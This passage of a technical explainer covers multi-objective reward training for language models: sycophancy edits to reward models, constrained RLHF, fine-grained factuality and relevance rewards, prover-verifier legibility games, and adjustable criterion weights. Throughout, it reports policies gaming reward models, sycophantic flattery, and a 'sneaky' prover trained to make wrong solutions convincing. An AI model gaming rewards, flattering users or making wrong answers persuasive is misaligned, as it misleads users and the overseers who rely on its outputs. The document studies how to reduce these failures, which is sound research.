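With w = (3, 1) and C = (1, 1), the fraction is 4/2 = 2. Setting λ = 1 gives w' = (1, −1), so moving h along C no longer changes the reward. Setting λ = 0.5 gives w' = (2, 0), which leaves half of the original effect.

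Multiplying out w'·h shows that the edit, like the probe penalty, subtracts a multiple of a linear score, C·h, from the reward. Here, though, the coefficient depends on how strongly the reward model already favours the attribute. At λ = 1, moving along C doesn't change the reward, so the policy isn't rewarded for finding wording that keeps lowering the score. Above 1, the edit becomes a penalty and the earlier objection applies again. The method also needs care when a reward model already disfavours sycophancy, as Starling-RM seemed to, because the edit would weaken that useful tendency.

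Liu and colleagues try values of λ from 0.125 to 2 and allow each edit to lower accuracy on 13,172 ordinary preference pairs by at most 2 percentage points. They choose the value within this limit that changes the scores most, which is always the largest because the change is proportional to λ. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by their influence on the rewards, without using preference labels, and combines up to four edits that together stay within the same limit.

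The table gives the average accuracy of five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The sycophancy-only column gives their accuracy with that one edit applied to every dataset.

| Benchmark | Original | Further fine-tuning | Sycophancy edit alone | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 50.8% |
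| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 68.8% | 73.9% |

The biggest gain is on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response to one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that had merely started to favour short answers would score well on it, so the limit on lost accuracy elsewhere is an important safeguard. Even after the edits, average accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict is only about chance.

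The sycophancy edit may remove more than sycophancy. For the smallest model, the method ranked sycophancy as the most influential attribute on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which test style rather than flattery. The choice of direction could explain this, because C includes anything in the representation that tends to accompany the attribute score. Liu and colleagues also tried the direction that the encoder's matching decoder uses to reconstruct each attribute. With this direction and one edit per dataset, the average gains fell from 6 to 16 points to about half a point. Recognising an attribute and correcting a reward for it therefore seem to require different directions.

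They then trained two policies with GRPO, one using RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model and the other using the same model with the combined edits. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' responses to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
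| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Unlike the probe study, this experiment trained policies and used a separate judge to rate both sycophancy and quality. The quality ratings did not fall. The sycophancy counts are small, at 8 responses against 4 for Qwen and 11 against 3 for Llama, and the Qwen difference could easily be chance.

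It is also unclear which edit reduced sycophancy. Applied alone, the sycophancy edit lowered this reward model's accuracy on all three benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with that edit alone, so the improvement may have come more from the corrections for other attributes.

### Limits in place of fixed penalties

Both methods fix their coefficients before the policy starts training. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) let the weights change during training. They argue that each component of a combined reward is useful only up to a certain level, which they call its proxy point, and that raising the component further makes responses worse.

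They studied this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which wrote the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One component of the reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of other measures of wording and diversity served as the gold reward in place of human ratings. When they trained on either component alone, the gold reward rose and then fell.

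Each component's proxy point depends on the level of the other components. Suppose quality is a + b − a² − b² − ab, where a and b are the levels of two components. When b is 0, quality peaks at 0.25 with a at 0.5, and likewise for b when a is 0. Raising both to 0.5 still gives only 0.25, because the last term, which represents their overlap, subtracts 0.25. Quality is highest, at about 0.33, when both are at one third. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the gold scores from their runs and also found a joint peak that differed from the two separate ones. They attribute the shift to correlation between the components.

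Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each component at its joint proxy point. Let v_i be the policy's expected reward on component i, θ_i the target, and v_KL the negative of the KL divergence from the original model. The method looks for a balance point of

$$\mathcal{L} = v_{KL} + \sum_i \xi_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

The policy is trained to raise this quantity, and the weights ξ_i, known as Lagrange multipliers, move to lower it. With step size η, each weight's update is

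$$\xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i)$$

If a component is below its target, its weight grows, and the policy gains more by raising it. Above the target, the weight shrinks and can turn negative, which makes the component a penalty. To keep training stable, Moskovitz and colleagues pass each weight through the tanh function, which limits it to between −1 and 1, and give the KL term the remainder:

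$$A = \Big(N - \sum_i \tanh \xi_i\Big) A_{KL} + \sum_i \tanh(\xi_i)\,A_i$$

Here N is the number of components and each A is an advantage. If ξ is 0.5 for intent and −0.2 for METEOR, the update uses weights of 0.46 for intent, −0.20 for METEOR and 1.74 for staying close to the original model.

Each run lasted 128,000 steps, with five random seeds. ξ-PPO finished with the highest gold score, slightly ahead of a version that set only minimum levels, and both beat PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since choosing the best fixed weights and finding the proxy points each took ten runs. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO remained more stable than PPO. Targets 10% too low or too high gave worse results, as did proxy points estimated separately for each component.

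This sensitivity is a practical problem because finding the targets requires a gold reward. A search that adjusted the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps also performed well and saved most of the computation. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. They tested only two components, both automatic measures, on one small model.

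*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a single learned reward model. There, tanh made the weights adjust too slowly, so they stayed high long after the policy had met its target. Clipping the weights to between −1 and 1 worked better.

A ceiling on the sycophancy score makes more sense than a target, which would reward flattery whenever the score fell below it. Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, sets a ceiling on harm by training the policy to maximise a helpfulness reward while keeping its expected harm score under a threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that adjustable multipliers guarantee such a limit only on average over training, and replaces them with a fixed penalty that applies only above the threshold.

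With a ceiling on the probe's score, a policy would gain nothing by lowering the score further once it was under the ceiling, which would reduce the pressure to exploit the probe. The policy could still get under the ceiling by changing its wording. The ceiling also applies to the average over prompts, so if it were set at 0, nine blunt answers that score −1 would offset one flattering answer that scores 9.

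## Accuracy against completeness and clarity: two training experiments

Developers want more accuracy, completeness and clarity, but training a policy for one of these can lower another. Two experiments measured this effect, the first on accuracy and completeness in answers to factual questions and the second on accuracy and clarity in mathematics.

### Three reward models for one answer

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a small language model by current standards, to answer ambiguous questions from supplied passages. One question was about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Two men held the office that year, so a complete answer names both.

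The researchers first fine-tuned the policy on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked the errors in one policy response to each of about 2,800 other questions, and the researchers used these marks to train three reward models.

| Reward model | What it scores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each sub-sentence, which ends at a comma, semicolon or full stop | −1 if irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, otherwise +1 |
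| Factuality | Each sentence, compared with the passages | −1 if false or unverifiable, otherwise +1 |
| Completeness | The whole response | A Bradley–Terry score that is higher when less information is missing |

The three models are separate networks with no shared backbone. Their labels are separate too, because annotators did not look for factual errors in text they had already marked as irrelevant. The factuality model therefore learned nothing from sentences marked only as irrelevant, so its scores for such sentences may be unreliable.

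In ordinary PPO training, the reward model's score arrives at the last token of the response. Here each score arrives at the end of the text it applies to. The reward at token t is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

R_k is the score from reward model k for segment j, and w_k is that model's weight. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if token t is the last token of the segment and 0 otherwise. The final term applies the KL penalty to each token a_t, given the text s_t before it. If the second sentence of an answer is false, the policy receives the penalty for the error at the end of that sentence, which helps PPO lower the probability of the right tokens.

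### Comparison with a single preference reward

For comparison, the same annotators judged four responses to each question in pairs, and Wu and colleagues trained one preference reward model on these judgments. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question. On held-out pairs, the preference model picked the better response 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model picked the more complete one 70.9% of the time. Annotators also agreed more often about specific errors than about which response was better overall.

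Annotators then evaluated the trained policies on 200 test questions. The policy with three rewards made fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors than the policy with the preference reward. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Annotators rated its answer better overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

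The reward models' own scores follow the same pattern. The share of sentences without a detected factual error was 74.9% before reinforcement learning, 78.1% with the preference reward and 81.6% with three rewards. For relevance, the share of acceptable sub-sentences fell from 51.3% to 48.2% with the preference reward and did not change with three rewards, so the relevance reward prevented a decline but produced no improvement.

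These results don't show how much separating the criteria contributed, because the three-reward policy also received its rewards at more points in the text. A policy that received all three scores at the end of the response would have separated the two effects, but the question-answering study didn't include one. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that timing alone can matter a great deal. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the classifier Perspective as the only reward model. One policy received a single reward at the end. The other received, after each sentence, the change in toxicity score that the sentence caused. These changes add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so only the timing differs. The toxicity score of the worst of four samples per prompt, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with a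 reward per sentence.

### Changing the weight on relevance

Wu and colleagues then retrained the policy with different weights on relevance, keeping the weights at 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Each setting required separate PPO runs, although other methods let developers change the weights after training.

| Weight on relevance | Relevant sub-sentences | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
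|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

Halving the weight made answers almost 50% longer. They became more complete, and a smaller share of their sentences contained factual errors, but more of the text was irrelevant.

The relevance weight can determine whether the policy gains by adding true but irrelevant detail. Suppose an answer already states the main fact, and the policy could add a true background sentence with two sub-sentences that the relevance model would mark as irrelevant. With a relevance weight of 0.3, the sentence adds 0.5 to the reward for being true and subtracts 0.6 for being irrelevant, for a total of −0.1. The total is −0.3 with a weight of 0.4 and +0.1 with a weight of 0.2, so the policy gains by adding the sentence only at 0.2.

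Relevance is a kind of precision, the share of the text that helps answer the question, and completeness is a kind of recall, the share of the needed information that the text includes. Adding doubtful material can lower precision but not recall, so a relevance reward favours stopping early, while a completeness reward favours writing more. During training, the relevance score rose quickly for 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness score fell and then rose, until both settled.

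Factuality also favours long answers in this setup, because every sentence that the model accepts as true earns another 0.5. Wu and colleagues removed one reward at a time and measured the effect on the development questions:

| Rewards | Relevant sub-sentences | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
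| No relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Removing the factuality reward shortened answers by 24, while removing the completeness reward shortened them by 8. The policy trained without the relevance reward copied long stretches of the passages. When the factuality reward was removed instead, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and often made things up.

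### Did longer answers contain fewer errors?

Factual errors fell by less than the percentages suggest. More than 80% of the errors annotators marked were in the part of a response that directly answers the question. Suppose this part is one sentence and is wrong 40% of the time. If the policy adds two sentences copied from the passages, each wrong 2% of the time, the error rate per sentence falls from 40% to about 15%, but the direct answer is wrong as often as before.

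Multiplying each error rate by the average length gives a rough count of errors per answer, assuming sentences are about equally long throughout. By this measure, answers contained as many detected errors at a relevance weight of 0.3 as at 0.4, and about 15% fewer at 0.2. The factuality model also made many of its mistakes on sentences that paraphrased the passages, so a policy could raise its score by copying instead of paraphrasing. All these scores come from the reward models that trained the policies. In the only check that didn't use these models, Wu and colleagues read 30 examples and found the expected differences between short, medium and long answers in 24.

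Some of the conflict between relevance and completeness is inherent in the task. If one reader wants only a prime minister's name and another also wants to know why the office changed hands, no single answer suits both.

The relevance model's errors make the conflict worse. The model judged 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and all 20 of the mistakes that Wu and colleagues examined involved background information. With a more accurate model, the policy could keep useful background and drop the rest, so greater completeness would reduce relevance less than it does in the table.

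The link between short answers and factual errors probably has more to do with the policy's limited ability. A stronger model could get the direct answer right without copying the surrounding text.

### What happens when accuracy is the only reward

Rewarding accuracy alone can lead a model to say too little or to add irrelevant facts. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to avoid mistakes by giving brief, uninformative answers, and finds a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for the share of true claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, and the number of true claims also rose. But a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, because some of the added facts had little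 to do with the question.

Adding a reward for detail raised accuracy and detail further, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Adding a reward for relevance instead raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept 23.1 points of the gain in accuracy. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the relevance reward kept the policy from increasing its reward with true but unhelpful sentences. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a general preference reward and a length penalty to guard against both failures.

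### A correctness score plus a preference score

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, tested a correctness score and a preference score separately and together. Their thinking-supervised reward model (TRM) takes a question, some documents and an answer as input. For each sentence in the answer, it first judges whether the documents support the sentence, then writes brief reasoning, and then judges whether the sentence is true.

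The two judgements can differ. If a document says that the novel *1984* came out in 1949, it may seem to support an answer that George Orwell wrote it that year, but he wrote it in 1948. Wu and colleagues' factuality model compares sentences only with the passages, so it isn't designed to catch errors like this.

The reward for sentence k of answer i is

$$r_{i,k} = \text{TRM}(i,k) + \beta\,\text{Prefer}(g,i)$$

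Prefer comes from a second model that compares the whole answer with a reference answer g, which the TRM judged entirely correct. It is positive if the new answer is better and negative otherwise, and every sentence in the answer receives the same value. The weight β controls how much this general usefulness counts. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with GRPO. Basic GRPO gives all the tokens of a response the same advantage, so it needs an extra rule for sentence-level rewards.

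The policies were tested on 94 difficult queries from Tencent's search engine and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset. GPT-4.1 judged whether each sentence in an answer was correct and compared the answer's usefulness with that of the original model's answer.

| Reward | Search: fully correct answers | Search: correct sentences | Search: wins–losses | CRUD: fully correct answers | CRUD: correct sentences | CRUD: wins–losses |
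|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48 | 88.8% | – | 66 | 90.8% | – |
| Preference only | 53 | 86.7% | 34–28 | 76 | 91.8% | 76–6 |
| Correctness only | 50 | 88.8% | 33–27 | 84 | 89.5% | 79–7 |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 43–20 | 86 | 94.9% | 85–3 |

Combining the correctness reward with the preference score gave the best results on every measure. Ma and colleagues added the preference score because they expected a pure correctness reward to favour short answers with little information. Yet the correctness-only policy won about as many usefulness comparisons as the preference-only policy. GPT-4.1 may penalise errors when it judges usefulness, which would make the usefulness and correctness measures overlap.

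The CRUD results show a slight sign of the expected problem. With the correctness reward alone, the number of fully correct answers rose from 66 to 84, but the average share of correct sentences fell. In the 16 answers that still had errors, only about a third of the sentences were correct, compared with almost three quarters in the original model's 34 flawed answers. Shorter answers would produce this pattern, since one wrong sentence lowers the share much more in a two-sentence answer than in a ten-sentence one, but so would a few answers that were wrong throughout.

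The correctness score detected errors poorly. Its F1 score for incorrect sentences, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its warnings that are right, was about 0.34, compared with 0.22 for marking every sentence as incorrect. The test sets are also small, so the gain of six fully correct search answers over the preference-only policy could be due to chance. Because the comparison includes only one combined policy per dataset, it doesn't show how accuracy and usefulness change with β.

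### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Clarity is harder to label than a missing fact. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures one part of clarity, called legibility, which is how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is right. The OpenAI study used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers.

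One large model, the prover, writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role, which the prompt specifies. In both roles it should convince a verifier, but its solution should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The verifier is a much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute in the main experiment. It reads a problem and a solution and returns a score V.

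Training proceeds in rounds. The verifier learns first, from correct and incorrect solutions z_c and z_w to the same problem, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z_c) - V(x,z_w)\big) + \lambda V^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second, averaged over solutions, keeps the scores centred on zero. The prover then trains with PPO against this verifier. In the next round, a new verifier also trains on the earlier provers' solutions, including wrong ones that the previous verifier scored highly, so the sneaky prover has to produce subtler errors.

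### How the reward combines correctness and clarity

The prover's reward starts from V′, the verifier's score minus the average score of the solutions sampled for the same problem and role. In the helpful role,

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the sneaky role, the first two cases swap. Here is an invented group of four solutions, with the reward that each would earn in either role:

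| Solution | V | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and hard to follow | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses more for the correct solution that is hard to follow than for the wrong one that is fairly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way to put convincingness ahead of correctness, though in their theoretical version of the game every correct solution earns the helpful prover more than any wrong one. This choice may have lowered the prover's accuracy, since the prover gains little from solving a hard problem in a way that the verifier can't follow.

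Kirchner and colleagues also tried a gated reward that puts correctness first. The helpful prover receives V if its solution is correct and −2 if it is wrong. This version trained less well. The helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles, and the verifier could probably distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones by style without checking the mathematics. The researchers did not test these solutions on people, so the experiment can't show how much the gated reward would have reduced legibility.

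### Can readers judge the solutions?

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same model by rewarding only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured legibility by asking 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model. The analysis left out four people who did no better than chance and used 15,983 judgements. Readers made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained for correctness alone as on those from a less optimised model, and they took longer to reach a correct judgement. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could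 not solve reliably, where readers most need to spot mistakes.

With the helpful prover, readers became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, even though the prover solved many more problems. No person rated clarity at any point, so this is good evidence that a small model can stand in for human readers during training.

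A solution that works through a problem three times is hard to finish reading within the 45-second limit even if every line is clear, so part of the baseline's result may come from length alone. The test also measures only whether readers can spot errors, not whether they learn how to solve the problem.

The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. In a pilot, ten readers' accuracy on its solutions fell over the rounds, as one would expect if the errors became subtler. But the readers saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results.

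### How much accuracy did legibility cost?

OpenAI reports that the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The team suspects that its figure for the tax is too high. The prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier checked, so it could not explore a messy approach and then write up a clean solution. The helpful and sneaky provers were also a single network with different prompts, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. The team left many training settings at their defaults, and stopping the baseline earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible model for comparison.

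Kim and Lee removed the first restriction by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only for correctness. A helpful translator then rewrites its solution for a small verifier, while a sneaky translator tries to make wrong answers convincing. The helpful translator is penalised if it changes the solver's final answer, and it also loses reward for making a wrong solution convincing.

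| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b for the solver and translator, and tested them on 1,024 school mathematics problems. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which largely explains why its accuracy was nearly identical. Whether people can check the translated solutions is harder to establish. Kim and Lee didn't test this with people, and observed only that the text became shorter and more structured. A translation can also keep the solver's answer without reflecting how the solver reached it.

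The comparison with the ordinary game is also hard to interpret, because the prover in that game had no room to reason before writing the proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low accuracy. Letting it reason privately first would show whether a second model is necessary. Still, their result suggests that much of the tax comes from making one text serve two purposes, and little from school mathematics itself.

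The reader's ability may set a firmer limit. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. They suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a solution however clearly the prover writes it. Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. Poor training settings could explain either failure.

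*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a similar tension in models that write long reasoning before they answer. Weaker models received unfinished reasoning from 12 such models and were scored on how well they completed the tasks. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning, the text from the most accurate models was among the least useful to the weaker ones. The study compares existing models, so it can't show that accuracy training caused the difference. Open reward models' scores did not track this usefulness, so a developer who wants reasoning that weaker models can follow would have to measure usefulness separately.

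## Policies whose criterion weights can be changed after training

Wu and colleagues reran PPO for each relevance weight they tried. With a large model, this takes so much compute that it is hard for a developer to compare many weightings or let each user choose one. Several methods postpone the choice until after training. Some train one policy per criterion and combine them later. Others train a single policy that takes the weights as input or has an output layer for each criterion. Users can also adjust SteerLM's behavior at the time of use, but they give it target ratings instead of weights.

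### Why mixing policies can replace mixing rewards

When the reward is a weighted sum of several criteria, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Training on criterion k alone would ideally give π_k ∝ π_ref e^(r_k/β). Raising each of these policies to the power w_k and multiplying them together gives

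$$\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)^{\sum_k w_k}\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

When the weights sum to 1, the two right-hand sides are identical. The best policy for any such weighting is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the single-criterion policies, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. No further training is necessary. If the weights don't sum to 1, multiplying by π_ref to the power 1 − Σw_k before rescaling corrects the difference.

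Suppose the original model is equally likely to give any of three responses, with β = 1 and equal weights on two criteria:

| Response | Scores | Best policy for first criterion | Best policy for second criterion | Geometric mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| B | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| C | (0, 2) | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

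The geometric mean favours the compromise, B, because a response needs a reasonable probability under both policies to get a high combined probability. Taking the plain average is the same as tossing a coin to decide which policy answers, so B is no more likely than before.

This result is exact for whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Rescaling the geometric mean over whole responses would require summing over every possible response. In practice, developers mix the policies' probabilities for the next token and rescale at each step. The rescaling factor depends on the text so far, so multiplying the resulting token probabilities together does not give the whole-response mixture.

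The same three responses show how large the error can be. Suppose A and C begin with the same word and B begins with a different one. Both policies give the shared word a probability of 0.65 and B's first word 0.35. Mixing the policies leaves these probabilities unchanged, so B ends up with 0.35 instead of 0.45. The policies differ only in the probabilities they give to what follows the shared word, and B has already been ruled out by then.

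The derivation also assumes that all the policies were trained from the same starting model with the same β and reached the exact optimum. In practice, training only approximately reaches the optimum, so experiments are needed to determine whether mixing works.

### Averaging the parameters

Running several policies at once is expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, instead average the policies' parameters θ, which gives a single model of the original size:

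$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\theta_k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

If training changes the parameters only slightly, each response's log-probability changes roughly in proportion. Averaging the policies' parameters then roughly averages their log-probabilities, which gives the geometric mean of their probabilities. This argument fails when the policies have moved far from their common starting point. Rame and colleagues note that averaging doesn't work for networks trained from scratch, and their proof covers only a simplified case with quadratic rewards.

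They therefore state two working hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores on every reward. This is a weak requirement, because choosing a specialist at random with the same weights would achieve that average in expectation. The second, stronger hypothesis is that the averaged models trace out the Pareto front.

In the main language experiment, the researchers used PPO to train two LLaMA-7b policies to summarise news, one with a reward model for completeness and the other with a reward model for factuality. The averaged models scored above the straight line between these two specialists, as the first hypothesis predicts. To test the second hypothesis, the researchers also trained separate policies on various weighted sums of the two rewards. They compared the fronts from averaging and retraining by hypervolume, measured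 here as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Retraining did better on news, scoring 0.340 to averaging's 0.367, but averaging did better on summaries of Reddit posts, scoring 1.176 to retraining's 1.186.

Two training runs thus produced results close to the front that otherwise required a separate run for each weighting. The same reward models were used to train and score the policies, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the summaries became more complete or more factual. A specialist that had learned to exploit its reward model would also score well.

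In an image-captioning experiment, averaging the two models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but it doubled the computation needed for generation. Averaging parameters adds no computation during generation once a developer has chosen the criterion weights. However, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that if every user has different weights, the system must build a new average for each query.

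### Giving the weights to one policy as input

Gupta and colleagues avoid this by training one policy that takes the weights in its prompt. For each training prompt, a program draws random weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and writes them at the start of the prompt. The policy produces two responses, and a separate reward model for each criterion scores both. The response with the higher weighted sum of scores wins, and a DPO update makes it more likely under those weights. Because the winning response can change with the weights, the policy has to learn to adjust its responses to them.

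They tested the method on conversation and summarisation, using two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. Conversation had rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Summarisation had one reward for overall quality and another for whether the source text supports the summary. The criteria conflict in both tasks. In summarisation, for example, the quality reward favours comprehensive summaries, while the source-support reward favours short ones.

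At eleven weightings from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the policy's front lay beyond those of a similar policy trained with reinforcement learning, a method based on supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded soups, except for a soup of specialists also trained with online DPO. That soup scored highest on each single criterion and had a wider front, but its trade-off was poorer in the middle because each specialist did badly on the criterion it had not trained on. With two criteria, the soups took the same total time to train as the single policy.

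This exception suggests that much of the advantage over rewarded soups came from online DPO rather than from putting the weights in the prompt. It also indicates that a developer who expects users to choose extreme weights would do better with specialists, while a single policy may work better for moderate weights.

The reward models used to train the policies also scored these fronts, so Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Their policy won more often than each of the baselines that Gemini judged, by 3 to 15%. In one example, a user asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, their policy advised against it and listed the risks, while the policy trained with reinforcement learning suggested making up a CV.

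How a policy responds to its weights depends heavily on the distribution they are drawn from during training. In the conversation task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In summarisation, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a policy that wrote nearly the same kind of summary whatever the prompt asked for. A developer can avoid both failures by changing the distribution, but must first plot the front to notice them. Even with a better distribution, the weights influence a response but don't guarantee that it will have any particular quality.

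*MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) lets the prompt specify levels as well as criteria, such as a high level of honesty. Its reward model has separate heads for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each of which classifies the level of a response. The policy's reward depends only on the criteria named in the prompt, and it increases when the heads assign a higher probability to the requested levels, relative to the average for each level.

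Such a policy can learn only the distinctions that the reward model can make. A reward model with 72 billion parameters identified the level correctly 96.5% of the time on the coarsest scale but 38.2% of the time on the finest, where a model with 7 billion parameters was correct 29.1% of the time. These figures count near misses as errors, so the finest scale may still give the policy useful feedback. But a control with many settings would suggest more precision than the reward model has.

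### A separate output layer for each criterion

A policy can also have separate heads. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025) give one language model several output layers on a shared backbone. Each layer returns a logit for every possible next token, a raw score that the model turns into a probability, whereas a reward head returns a single score. Each layer starts as a copy of the model's original output layer with small random changes. DPO then uses each pair of responses to train the backbone and the layer for the criterion the pair was labelled on, such as accuracy or engagement.

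At the time of use, the model adds the logits with the chosen weights, which is the token-by-token geometric mean. Let h be the backbone's representation of the text so far and W_k the matrix of layer k. Then

$$\sum_k w_k\,W_k^\top h = \Big(\sum_k w_k\,W_k\Big)^{\!\top} h$$

For these layers, averaging the parameters is therefore the same as mixing the logits. Shen and colleagues measured 13% more latency and 7% more memory with two layers than with one, but a developer who has settled on the criterion weights could merge the layers and avoid both increases.

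The table gives results on mathematics problems for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. A judge model, calibrated on human ratings, scored engagement.

| Policy | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 50.1% |
| One layer, DPO on all pairs together | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Separate policies with averaged parameters | 72.6% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy layer only | 73.5% | 86.7% |
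| Engagement layer only | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Both layers, equal weights | 72.5% | 87.3% |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the new design raised engagement by about 15 points at similar accuracy. The two layers differ by less than one point on accuracy and less than two on engagement, so moving all the weight from one to the other changes little. Most of the gain must therefore come from the shared backbone, which every setting uses. Two nearly identical layers would also produce the smooth control and limited interference between criteria that Shen and colleagues describe.

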